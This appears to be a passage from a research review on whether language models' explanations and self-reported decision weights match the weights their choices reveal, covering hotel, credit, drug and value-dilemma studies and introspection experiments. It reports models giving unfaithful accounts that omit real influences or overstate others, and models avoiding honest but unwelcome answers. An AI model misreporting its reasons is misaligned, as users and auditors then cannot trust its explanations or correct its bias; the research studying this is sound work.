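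Explanations may also have reflected the number of reviews without mentioning it, which a keyword count would miss. A high rating had a larger effect when it came from many reviews, so the models seem to have used the number of reviews partly to judge how much to trust the rating. If a model recommends a hotel for its "excellent guest rating", the number of reviews may have contributed to that judgment, but a keyword count records only the rating.

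The brand figures are hard to compare because the 55% comes from one model and the 2.0% is an average over twelve. That model might have given brand more weight than the others. Mention rates also don't show whether an explanation treated chain membership as an advantage or a drawback. This matters because chain membership slightly lowered a hotel's chances on average, and lowered them most for the couple who cared about sustainability. It had no detectable effect for the business traveller, who had asked for reliability. If the models often praised chains to that user, they were citing a plausible reason that had not affected the recommendation.

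### How far to trust the hotel audit

With only eight cues, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. At least half of the twelve correlations are below that, so they are weak evidence about any single model.

The correlation can also hide the omissions that matter most. Spearman's formula for ranking *n* cues is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

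Suppose a model's explanations rank guest rating, price and the eco-certificate correctly but never mention the number of reviews or list position. Those two cues fall from fourth and fifth place to seventh and eighth, and the three weakest cues each rise by two places. The rank correlation is then 1 − 6 × (9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 4) / (8 × 63), or 0.64. Explanations can therefore score in the observed range if they describe the main influences well but completely omit two others.

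All twelve correlations were positive, which would be unlikely if explanations had nothing to do with choices. But the explanations could correlate with these models' weights without self-knowledge, because anyone who assumed that travellers care most about ratings and price could write such explanations without seeing the choices. A better test would be whether differences between the models' explanations match differences between their weights. If models know their own weights, for example, those that gave the eco-certificate more weight should also mention it more often.

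Eight of the eleven models in the repeated trials never varied their choices, which is also surprising because a temperature of 0.7 normally introduces some randomness. These eight included Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, and all the Claude and Gemini models in the test. They may have had strong preferences, but random sets of hotels should include some near-ties. A system that ignored the temperature setting or returned stored answers would produce the same pattern. If that happened, the repeats show little about how consistent the models are. The cue weights would still be usable because they come from thousands of different sets.

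The hotel names failed the placebo test. If they had no effect on the answers, as Baig and colleagues expected, the test statistic would have been around 39, but it was 254. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because a standard likelihood-ratio test treats answers as independent. Many of the 61,459 answers came from different models or repeated runs responding to the same sets, so a chance pattern in a few hundred sets can look like strong evidence.

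The analysis is also missing about 3% of the expected explanations. Twelve models making 3,024 choices each should have produced 36,288, but the analysis covers 35,223, and too few answers were unreadable to explain the gap. The missing explanations are unlikely to change the rankings much. The paper describes a plan to put the raw answers in a public repository, but according to its data statement, they are available only on request.

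Baig and Ali disclose that they work for Fandaqah, a Saudi travel and hospitality company, which also supplied the computing resources and access to the models. Part of the paper advises hotels on how to get AI assistants to recommend them, so a company in the sector could benefit from interest in the subject. It is harder to see why Fandaqah would prefer a particular result on whether the models' explanations match the estimated weights.

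### Naming the most important attribute

A study can avoid some of the problems with average mention rates by matching an account to each decision. Freedman and Toni did this in June 2026 by having models name the most important attribute each time they chose between drugs, policies or software packages. They tested each of their four model families with and without extra reasoning.

For each model and type of decision, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. They coded the levels low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. Suppose, for example, that efficacy has a coefficient of 1.2 and safety 0.8. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, which adds 1.2 in its favour, and drug B is two levels better on safety, which adds 1.6. If the drugs are otherwise equal, the regression predicts that the model will choose B. Safety is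 then the *driver*, the attribute that most favours the predicted option.

The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, and a rule that picked the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. So the models had priorities that carried over to new cases. But the attribute they named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time.

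This figure understates the agreement because of how the researchers defined the driver. When the regression predicted the wrong option, the driver was a point in favour of the option the model had rejected, so a sensible reason for the model's actual choice could not match it. If all the matches came from the correctly predicted choices, the agreement rate for those choices was 61.0 / 80.4, or 76%.

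But even 76% is not very impressive, because there were few plausible attributes to name. If all levels were equally common, usually only one or two of the four attributes favoured the chosen option. By a rough calculation, picking one of those attributes at random would match the driver about two thirds of the time.

Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives each model's results averaged over the three types of decision. The last column is the match rate divided by the share of choices predicted correctly, which is the highest possible agreement rate among those choices.

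| Model | Extra reasoning | Choices predicted | Named attribute matched driver | Maximum agreement when prediction was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 87% | 70% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 86% | 78% | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano | No | 83% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | Yes | 80% | 64% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 83% | 60% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 82% | 69% | 85% |
| Ministral-3-14B | No | 77% | 56% | 73% |
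| Ministral-3-14B | Yes | 65% | 44% | 67% |

With extra reasoning, GPT-5-mini may have named what drove its choice in as many as nine out of ten correctly predicted choices, far more often than random picking would. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5-nano did worse than random picking, even though its choices were almost as predictable. Extra reasoning improved the match rate by 9 to 16 points in three of the model families. The Ministral comparison is less informative because it used a separately trained version of the model for reasoning, and that version's choices were much harder to predict.

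The reasons the model named also varied between answers to the same problem. Freedman and Toni changed the order of the attributes, swapped the options and repeated each prompt three times. Any two of these answers chose the same option 73% of the time and named the same attribute 62% of the time. No single attribute could match all the named reasons, so part of the mismatch with the estimated weights comes from inconsistency in the model's account rather than a consistently mistaken belief about its priorities.

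The regression may be wrong about which attribute most influenced a choice. To check it, the researchers either *equalized* an attribute, by setting it to medium for both options, or dropped it from the description. They did this in three settings, with GPT-5-mini choosing drugs, Qwen3-14B choosing policies and Ministral-3-14B choosing software, all without extra reasoning. In 314 cases, the model had named one attribute and the regression had identified another as the strongest influence on its choice.

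| Change to the case | Choice changed when applied to the regression's driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Equalize the attribute | 59.6% | 30.6% |
| Drop the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |

The study's best evidence that the mismatch is real comes from cases where the regression and the model's own account disagreed. In those cases, changing the attribute identified by the regression was much more likely to change the model's choice than changing the attribute the model named. The named attributes may also have mattered, since changing them altered about a third of the choices. But some of those choices might have changed anyway, given how often the models' answers varied.

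The pattern was similar in a harder test, where GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B chose cybersecurity plans for a hospital based on six attributes. The regressions predicted 85% and 89% of their choices, and the models named the driver 64% and 56% of the time. This time the driver was the attribute that most favoured the option the model had chosen, so wrong predictions can't explain the gap. Making an attribute equal for both plans changed the named reason more often than it changed the choice. Freedman and Toni interpret this as a sign that reported reasons are less stable than the underlying policy, but an accurate account would also change in many of these cases, because an attribute that is the same for both plans can't be the reason for preferring one of them.

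### Reporting weights as numbers

In *Worth the Weight*, models and 436 people completed the home-buying version of Cash and Oppenheimer's Knowledge of Weights task. At the end, they reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

In the first study, GPT-4o's reported weights reflected its choices significantly less well than people's reflected theirs. The second study tested three more advanced models, ChatGPT5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their reports were at least as accurate as people's. People's reported and estimated weights typically correlated at about 0.5 in Cash and Oppenheimer's earlier studies.

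*Worth the Weight* concludes that models can form and maintain accurate knowledge of their own decision processes, and that this ability is relatively new. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a July survey of research on whether models can assess their own thinking, describes the result similarly. The improved accuracy matters whatever its cause, because a user who asks one of these models for its weights should get a more useful answer than GPT-4o would have given. But a model could report its weights accurately without any special access to how it made its choices.

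The model may infer the weights from its own answers. If its earlier choices are still in the conversation, it can reread all of them, whereas a person has to remember theirs. Newer models may just be better at finding the pattern. Observers in Morris and colleagues' study did fairly well at the same kind of inference when they saw someone else's choices. An equivalent test would be to give a different model the record of choices and see whether it estimates the weights as accurately.

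The model's account might also reflect what people generally consider important in a home. If the model's choices follow the same priorities, the account will be accurate even though it isn't based on those choices. Researchers can reduce this problem by training a model to have unusual weights.

Consistency may explain part of the models' advantage over people, since careless choices lower a person's score even if they know their own priorities. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than people in Abdel Haq and colleagues' life-story experiment. If the models in *Worth the Weight* were too, they could have matched people's scores with somewhat less self-knowledge.

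### Protected attributes in credit decisions

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared models' decisions with those of real organizations. In one of their two studies, five models classified 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks. The applicants varied on 20 cues, such as loan length, amount requested and credit history. Some cues were personal characteristics called *protected attributes*, and anti-discrimination law restricts their use in decisions. Using a balanced sample of 600 applicants, the researchers fitted one regression to the original credit ratings and a separate one to each model's decisions.

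Each cue's weight is its share of the decision-maker's full set of coefficients. In the original ratings, a cue that combined sex and marital status had a weight of 0.16, and whether the applicant was a foreign worker had a weight of 0.13. The models' average weights were lower, at 0.08 and 0.11. When the prompt described how the organization had weighted the cues, the models gave more weight to ordinary financial cues but not to the protected ones. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the other.

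The models also labelled how important the cues were in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status "HIGH" in 56.8% of cases. In the regressions, however, the models relied on protected attributes less than the organization did. Weller and Barkett treat this contrast as an example of unfaithful reasoning.

How well the labels match Claude's weights depends on which decisions the labels describe. Without information about the organization's policy, Claude's weight on foreign-worker status was 0.15, slightly above the organization's own 0.13 and close to the weight the organization gave to housing, so "high" might be a fair description. When the prompt included the policy, Claude's weight fell to 0.03, and the same label would be seriously misleading.

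Claude's weights are also uncertain because it classified only 9.2% of the balanced sample, about 55 applicants, as good risks. With so few, it is hard to separate the effects of 20 cues, some of which have several categories. The label also might not refer to causal weight. A model could call an attribute highly important because it is legally sensitive.

The models' decisions matched the original ratings only 44% to 54% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the regression on those ratings. Judgment analysis can estimate how a judge weighs the cues even when the judge is consistently wrong, so this poor performance is less of a problem than it may seem. The cues predicted the models' own decisions well, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94. AUC is the probability that a regression ranks a randomly chosen applicant whom the model approved above one whom it rejected.

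If the researchers' interpretation is right, Claude overstated its reliance on a protected attribute, whereas people usually worry that a model will rely on one without admitting it. An auditor who believed the labels would then suspect more discrimination than the decisions contained, and might change a system without reducing its actual bias.

Weller and Barkett also told the models how their weights differed from the organization's and asked them to correct the difference. Grok 4.1 Fast had approved 37.5% of the credit applicants. After feedback that its approval rate was too low, it approved 99.5%. The other study used 1,000 fair-trial decisions by the European Court of Human Rights and measured the *cosine similarity* between each model's weights and the court's, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Similar feedback increased Claude Haiku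 4.5's similarity to the court by 0.755 but reduced Grok's by 0.346. Even when a model has accurate information about its weights, it may not be able to adjust them as instructed.

### Why the results differ

The four studies did not ask models for the same thing.

| Study | Model's account | What the account could cover | Comparison with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | One or two sentences of explanation | Anything | Rankings of eight cues |
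| Freedman and Toni | The most important attribute, or a score for each | Four or six listed attributes | The strongest influence in each case |
| *Worth the Weight* | Weights in two formats | Six listed attributes | Reported weights against estimated ones |
| Weller and Barkett | An importance label | Listed cues | Frequency of labels against regression weights |

In the hotel audit, the models had to give a reason but could choose what to include. Such an explanation can be accurate and still omit most of the influences, and the model may select points that the user will find persuasive. A model asked for weights has to address every listed cue. In the invented job example from the first section, pay had an importance share of 57% but appeared in only 25% of explanations. The same model might still report a weight of about 57% for pay if asked. Its explanations would then misrepresent its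 priorities even though its reported weights were accurate.

Asking a model for weights has a different limitation, because the model reports only on the listed cues. If a model in the home-buying task tended to choose whichever home came first, the six reported weights would not reflect that. The hotel audit could detect that explanations left out list position because the researchers had randomized it and searched the explanations for it. The accurate reports in *Worth the Weight* are therefore compatible with the omissions in the hotel audit. They are evidence that models can describe the relative importance of labelled considerations, but not that models can identify every influence on their choices.

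The results also depend on how the model's account is scored. In the hotel audit, guest rating and price had almost equal importance shares on average. A model that swapped these two but ranked every other cue correctly would have a rank correlation of 0.98, yet it would fail a test of naming the most important cue overall. A match rate of 61% therefore can't be compared with a correlation of 0.69. Average rankings also don't show whether an explanation fits the individual case, since a model might mention price in the right share of its hotel explanations but in the wrong ones.

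The best way to ask a model which attribute drove its choice seems to depend on the model and the decision. Freedman and Toni had models name one attribute with their choice and, in a new conversation, score every attribute. The two methods had almost identical average match rates. But when Qwen3-14B made policy choices without extra reasoning, the attribute it named matched the driver 70% of the time, while the one it scored highest matched only 46% of the time. When GPT-5-mini chose drugs, also without extra reasoning, scoring did better, at 79% compared with 67% for naming.

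Differences between models also explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4o did worse than people at reporting its weights, but three newer models did not. GPT-5-mini named the driver more often than the smaller GPT-5-nano. But the gap may not disappear as models improve. The hotel audit included several models from 2026, and the explanations it collected still rarely mentioned the number of reviews. The newest models in *Worth the Weight* date from 2025, so its results can't establish whether the weights models report when asked have become more accurate since then.

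None of the four studies collected both spontaneous explanations and a full set of requested weights for the same choices by the same model. Collecting both would separate the effect of how the model is asked from the effects of the model and the task. If the requested weights matched the estimated ones but the explanations didn't, the model could give an accurate account when asked but would not normally volunteer it. If neither matched, asking for the weights directly would not produce an accurate account either.

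## Experiments in which the true weights were trained in

As in the home-buying task, a model may report its weights accurately just because it knows what people usually care about. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) saw signs of this in Qwen3, a family of open models. Before any special training, every model except the smallest reported its weights better than chance, and the larger models were more accurate. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

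To prevent such guesses, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini random preferences by *fine-tuning* them, which means training them further on new examples.

### Training in random preferences

The researchers invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. Each agent had a target weight for each attribute, drawn at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

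Each agent chose the option whose attributes had the highest weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 for ceiling height and 50 for natural light. Condo A's ceiling is higher than condo B's by half of the possible range, and A has more natural light by 60% of the range. If the condos are otherwise equal, A's score minus B's is −80 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.6 = −10, so Macbeth chooses B.

The researchers trained both models on the same 5,000 examples, 50 choices by each agent. The examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new decisions for each agent, each in a new conversation, and estimated the weights from those decisions by logistic regression.

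For each agent, the researchers then showed the model ten more pairs of options and asked it to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving a decision. They averaged the ten answers. Each report came from a new conversation, so a model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices, as the models in *Worth the Weight* may have done.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
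|---|---|---|
| Target and estimated weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and estimated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The original model's reported weights and the fine-tuned model's estimated weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row is the control for guessing from common sense. Random targets alone don't rule out such guessing, because fine-tuning may leave some of a model's usual preferences in place, and the model could guess those. The researchers therefore gave the reporting prompts to the original models, which had the same general knowledge but had never seen the agents' choices. The original models' answers were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models were using, so common sense can explain very little of the 0.54 and 0.50.

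The first row is a rare check on judgment analysis itself. Nobody knows the true weights of a human judge or an ordinary language model, but here the researchers knew which weights they had tried to train in, and regression recovered them well. The correlations are below 1 partly because 50 choices give imprecise estimates and partly because the models may not have learned the target weights exactly. The correlations between the estimates and the weights the models actually used are therefore probably higher than 0.84 and 0.87. In their 2026 replication, Atkinson and colleagues reached 0.92 with one version of Qwen3-32B from only 16 decisions per agent, using the probability the model gave to each answer instead of only its choice.

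However, the agents always added up weighted attributes, as the regression assumes. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well regression works on a model that takes shortcuts, such as deciding by a single cue.

### Training models to report their weights

Plunkett and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on examples of accurate reports, each pairing a reporting prompt with an agent's target weights. They trained the models on one example for each of 50 agents and tested the models' reports for the other 50. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

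These figures are close to the highest this training could be expected to produce. A model that reported the target weights perfectly would score only about 0.84 or 0.87, because that is how well the targets match the estimated weights. The researchers decided against using the estimated weights as the correct answers, because the models' departures from the targets probably reflected common-sense preferences, and a model might have improved just by learning to report those.

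The last experiment tested preferences that nobody had trained in. The models chose for 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, based on their own ideas of what each would want. Before the report training, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, and afterwards at 0.71 and 0.70. The best human result, from Morris and colleagues' home-rental studies, is a little higher, although they calculated the correlation separately for each person.

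This improvement matters most for auditing ordinary models, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Jean Valjean's preferences come from the model's general knowledge, so common sense again predicts them well. The examples may have taught the models to express that knowledge better, for instance by giving price a negative weight rather than using a positive one to mean "important". Training a comparison model on reports in the same format, but with the weights shuffled between agents, would help distinguish better self-knowledge from better use of the scale.

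### Whether the models are introspecting

A model that learned to choose as Macbeth would might have learned both a tendency to pick low ceilings and the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ones. It could then report the fact without using whatever drives its choices. This seems especially likely with fictional characters, but the models reported their weights about as well in later runs where they chose for themselves.

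Jan Betley and colleagues had faced the same problem earlier in 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices and found that the models could describe their new attitude to risk, although the examples never described it. They could not tell whether the attitude caused the description or the training had produced both separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named the second possibility *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They point out that a model that has merely stored the fact that it takes risks will keep saying so even if it becomes cautious. Plunkett and colleagues accept that causal bypassing may explain their own results.

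A more demanding test is therefore to change a model's behaviour and check whether its self-description changes too. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test in *Looking Inward*. They first trained GPT-4o to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character or whether it would pick the option that made more money. They then changed how it answered by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

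More recent results are mixed. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. A trained model's explanations often fitted its own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were supposed to describe. When other training changed the model's behaviour, its explanations changed to match, even without new examples of correct explanations. This worked only while the explanations used for training stayed close enough to the model's actual behaviour.

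In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results with a much simpler quantity. They trained small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, to report the activity of a single artificial neuron. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value during a run, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had apparently learned to predict the value from other signals that usually accompanied it. Including overwritten values in the training fixed most of the problem.

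A neuron's activity is very different from a preference, but the result is a warning about training models on correct reports. The correlation of 0.74 on new agents shows that GPT-4o's reports are usually right, but they might not be if something changed the weights without changing the signals that the reports depend on.

### Whether an outsider could do as well

Some researchers think a report counts as introspection only if the model has better access to the answer than others do. Binder and colleagues tested for this by comparing how well models predicted their own answers and each other's. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change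 its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict properties of its own answers by *self-simulation*, in which it internally works out what it would answer and then identifies the property in question. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story. Self-simulation is a less likely explanation for accurate reports of weights, because one simulated choice between two condos reveals very little about how much ceiling height counts. The model would have to simulate many choices and compare them.

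Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair comparison needs two nearly identical models. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning. For pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, they measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability and asked it which was grammatical. A model's answers did predict its own probabilities, but no better than expected from how similar the models were. For example, the answers did not predict the model's own probabilities clearly better than those of a copy trained from a different random starting point.

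The equivalent test for cue weights would compare GPT-4o's reports with GPT-4o-mini's weights, since both models were trained on the same 100 agents. If the reports matched GPT-4o-mini's weights as closely as GPT-4o's own, they would reflect what GPT-4o had learned about the agents rather than how it was making its own choices. The control with the original models doesn't address this, because those models had not been trained on the agents.

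*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily a test can credit a model with self-knowledge it may not have. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had learned to predict labels based on its own internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do just as well from the input text alone. They also re-examined a test of whether models can detect a concept that researchers have added directly to their internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent, but they often reported the same kind of tampering when researchers had only prompted them to be obsessed with a word. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

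Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the random-weights experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They think it deals well with the possibility that the model worked out the answer from the prompt. But they add that an outsider with access to the model's choices can also estimate its weights from them, as the researchers did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model's report must be more reliable than any method available to someone else that takes no more effort.

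### Evidence from inside the models

In their October 2026 replication, Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, looked inside the network for the source of the reports. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the choices of 100 agents with random weights. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9 between target and estimated weights. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new weights accurately. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models were negatively correlated with their estimated weights, so relying on them would have been worse than guessing. The researchers can't fully explain the negative correlation.

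Even the largest model learned to report much later than it learned to choose. The researchers adjusted its training settings and tested it at two points:

| Training step | Target and estimated weights | Estimated and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

So training a model on choices doesn't automatically teach it to describe them, although a stored description could still form late in training. Not every model showed the delay. Google's Gemma-4 31B either learned both abilities together or never learned to report well. The early decline in Qwen's reports largely disappeared when the researchers let it reason before answering, although they tried this on only one training run.

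Atkinson and colleagues then compared the accurate and inaccurate versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the accurate version relied on preference information stored five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate one. The position seems to matter, because a 14-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way couldn't report its weights accurately, but reported them much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that information stored early is available to the parts of the network that put things into words.

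If reports draw on the same stored preferences as choices, the same parts of the network should matter for both tasks. To test this, the researchers used a small set of added weights to teach one new agent's preferences to each of 32 pairs of models. One model in each pair reported accurately and the other did not. The researchers scored how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and ran the model on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect.

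This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a model has two entirely separate stores, one for choosing and one for describing. But the evidence is about groups of models and can't yet show whether a single report is accurate, because the similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlapped. Across 100 agents within one model, similarity was also only weakly related to accuracy (r = 0.20).

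Singh and colleagues reserve the term introspection for reports based on an internal representation *of* the preference, not just on the preference itself. By that standard, a model that uses the same stored weights to choose a condo and to fill in a questionnaire may not be introspecting. This distinction should matter less to an auditor than causal bypassing does, because if choices and reports depend on the same stored weights, changing those weights should change both.

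## Value rankings compared with choices in concrete situations

Other studies examine values such as honesty and privacy rather than the cues in a particular case. Researchers rank a model's values once from its choices between values in the abstract and again from its choices in described situations, then compare the two rankings. They usually call a mismatch a *stated-revealed gap*. In some studies the two rankings seem unrelated, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers ask the questions.

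### How a value ranking differs from cue weights

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure that later work has reused. They drew 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on how their models should behave. To get a stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between every pair of values, using five questions such as "Which is more important to uphold".

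The second ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values that supported each action. Each choice a model made counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the other. The researchers turned these results into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players by whom they beat.

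The rank correlation between each model's stated ranking of values and the ranking implied by its choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices.

A value's rating is not an estimate of its weight, because the researchers did not vary the details of the dilemmas independently. In one dilemma, an AI system that grades creative writing notices a hint that a student is in trouble at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported the hint, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Chiu and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between care and privacy. However, the system's instructions limited it to technical feedback, so a model that did not report the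 hint may have been following instructions. A cue-weight experiment would separate these explanations by independently varying the instructions, the seriousness of the hint and the student's wish for secrecy.

The abstract questions also don't specify how much of each value is at stake. Privacy violation is one of seven risky behaviours that the dilemmas were meant to expose, so the models may often have chosen privacy because the breaches were serious. Across ten models, privacy also ranked 5.9 places higher on average when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems.

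### From general principles to particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured how far a model's choices move away from a principle it has endorsed. They wrote 23 general questions, each with two possible answers that stood for competing principles, and asked each question in ten paraphrases. They then presented scenarios in which each option matched one of the principles. If A is the principle the model usually endorsed, the deviation is

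D = |P(A in the scenarios) − P(A in the general questions)|

The share of answers that followed the endorsed principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 35.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

However, a model can follow one rule consistently and still have a large deviation. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It refused when swerving would hit two people, which Gu and colleagues count as a deviation. But the general question was about sacrificing one person, and someone could consistently accept sacrificing one person but not two. If half the scenarios involved one victim and half involved two, this person would have a deviation of 0.5. The deviation therefore depends on which scenarios the researchers include, and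 Gu and colleagues wrote theirs to find the points where choices change.

Gu and colleagues also report the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If p is the probability of A in the general questions and q is its probability in the scenarios, it is

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

GPT-4.1's divergence averaged 0.697 and Gemini's 0.424, which the researchers interpret as deeper changes in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But the deviation and the divergence are both calculated from the same answer frequencies, and the divergence gives extra weight to shifts away from near-unanimous answers. A fall from 90% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.51, while an equal fall from 70% to 30% gives 0.34. In one set of GPT-4.1's scenarios, the deviation was 1, which should make the divergence infinite, but the reported figure is 2.514. The researchers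 must have adjusted the probabilities somehow, and the averages depend on that adjustment.

In the most convincing example, GPT-4.1 played a man called Peter and chose a more attractive partner over one who earned more. When it played a woman called Kate with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the higher earner. Its explanation for Kate's choice mentioned compatibility and stability but not gender. The comparison resembles a cue-weight experiment because the two situations are nearly identical. It is a single case, but it reveals a likely influence that the explanation left out.

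Researchers disagree about whether choices in such scenarios count as revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that they don't, because the choices have no consequences. In their experiments, each of 20 models had to carry out the task it chose. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Asking models how important honesty is might well miss this tendency.

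Wang and colleagues also classify the choices in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) as stated preferences. In that study, models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and the researchers tested whether a *utility function* could describe the choices. Such a function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the model tends to choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. Wang and colleagues found the same trend with tasks that the models had to perform. But a model with coherent preferences can still describe them wrongly, because coherence only means that its choices fit together, for example that it doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

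The objection to hypothetical scenarios matters less in studies of advice. A model that recommends a job in a hypothetical scenario is doing what it would do for a real user, and even when the advice is real, the user bears the consequences rather than the model.

### What happens when models can decline to choose

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because, on average, 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the questions asked it to pick a side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) investigated how such answers affect the results. It tested 24 models on Chiu and colleagues' 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas, with and without the options to answer that the values or actions were equal or that it depended. It left neutral answers out of the rankings.

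When models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two value rankings varied widely. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract questions raised the correlation across models, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

An invented example with three values shows how this can happen. Each pair of values comes up in ten abstract questions and ten dilemmas, and each cell lists the first value's wins, then the second's.

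| Pair | Abstract, forced | Abstract, neutral allowed | Dilemmas, forced | Dilemmas, neutral allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and care | 2–8 | 2–0 | 8–2 | 0–1 |
| Truthfulness and creativity | 6–4 | 6–0 | 9–1 | 0–1 |
| Care and creativity | 10–0 | 4–0 | 7–3 | 1–0 |
| Ranking by win rate | Care, truthfulness, creativity | Truthfulness, care, creativity | Truthfulness, care, creativity | Care, creativity, truthfulness |

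When abstract questions force a choice between truthfulness and care, the model has no clear preference in eight cases out of ten. It picks care in all eight, perhaps because the word sounds kinder. These near-arbitrary answers put care first in the ranking, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the ranking from the forced dilemmas. When the model can give a neutral answer, it does so in those eight cases, leaving only the two clear preferences for truthfulness, and the correlation rises to 1.

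In the dilemmas, the model gives a neutral answer 27 times out of 30 when it can. Two of the other three are unusual cases where truthfulness loses, such as one where a lie would save a child. The correlation between the two rankings that allow neutral answers is −0.5, although the model would still make the same 30 choices if forced. With so few answers left, the ranking depends on which cases were easy for the model. These could be exceptions, as here, or a small random sample, which would give a correlation near zero on average.

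In the study's abstract questions, models could give a neutral answer instead of ranking a pair, and they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Variants of one 8-billion-parameter Mistral model also gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas.

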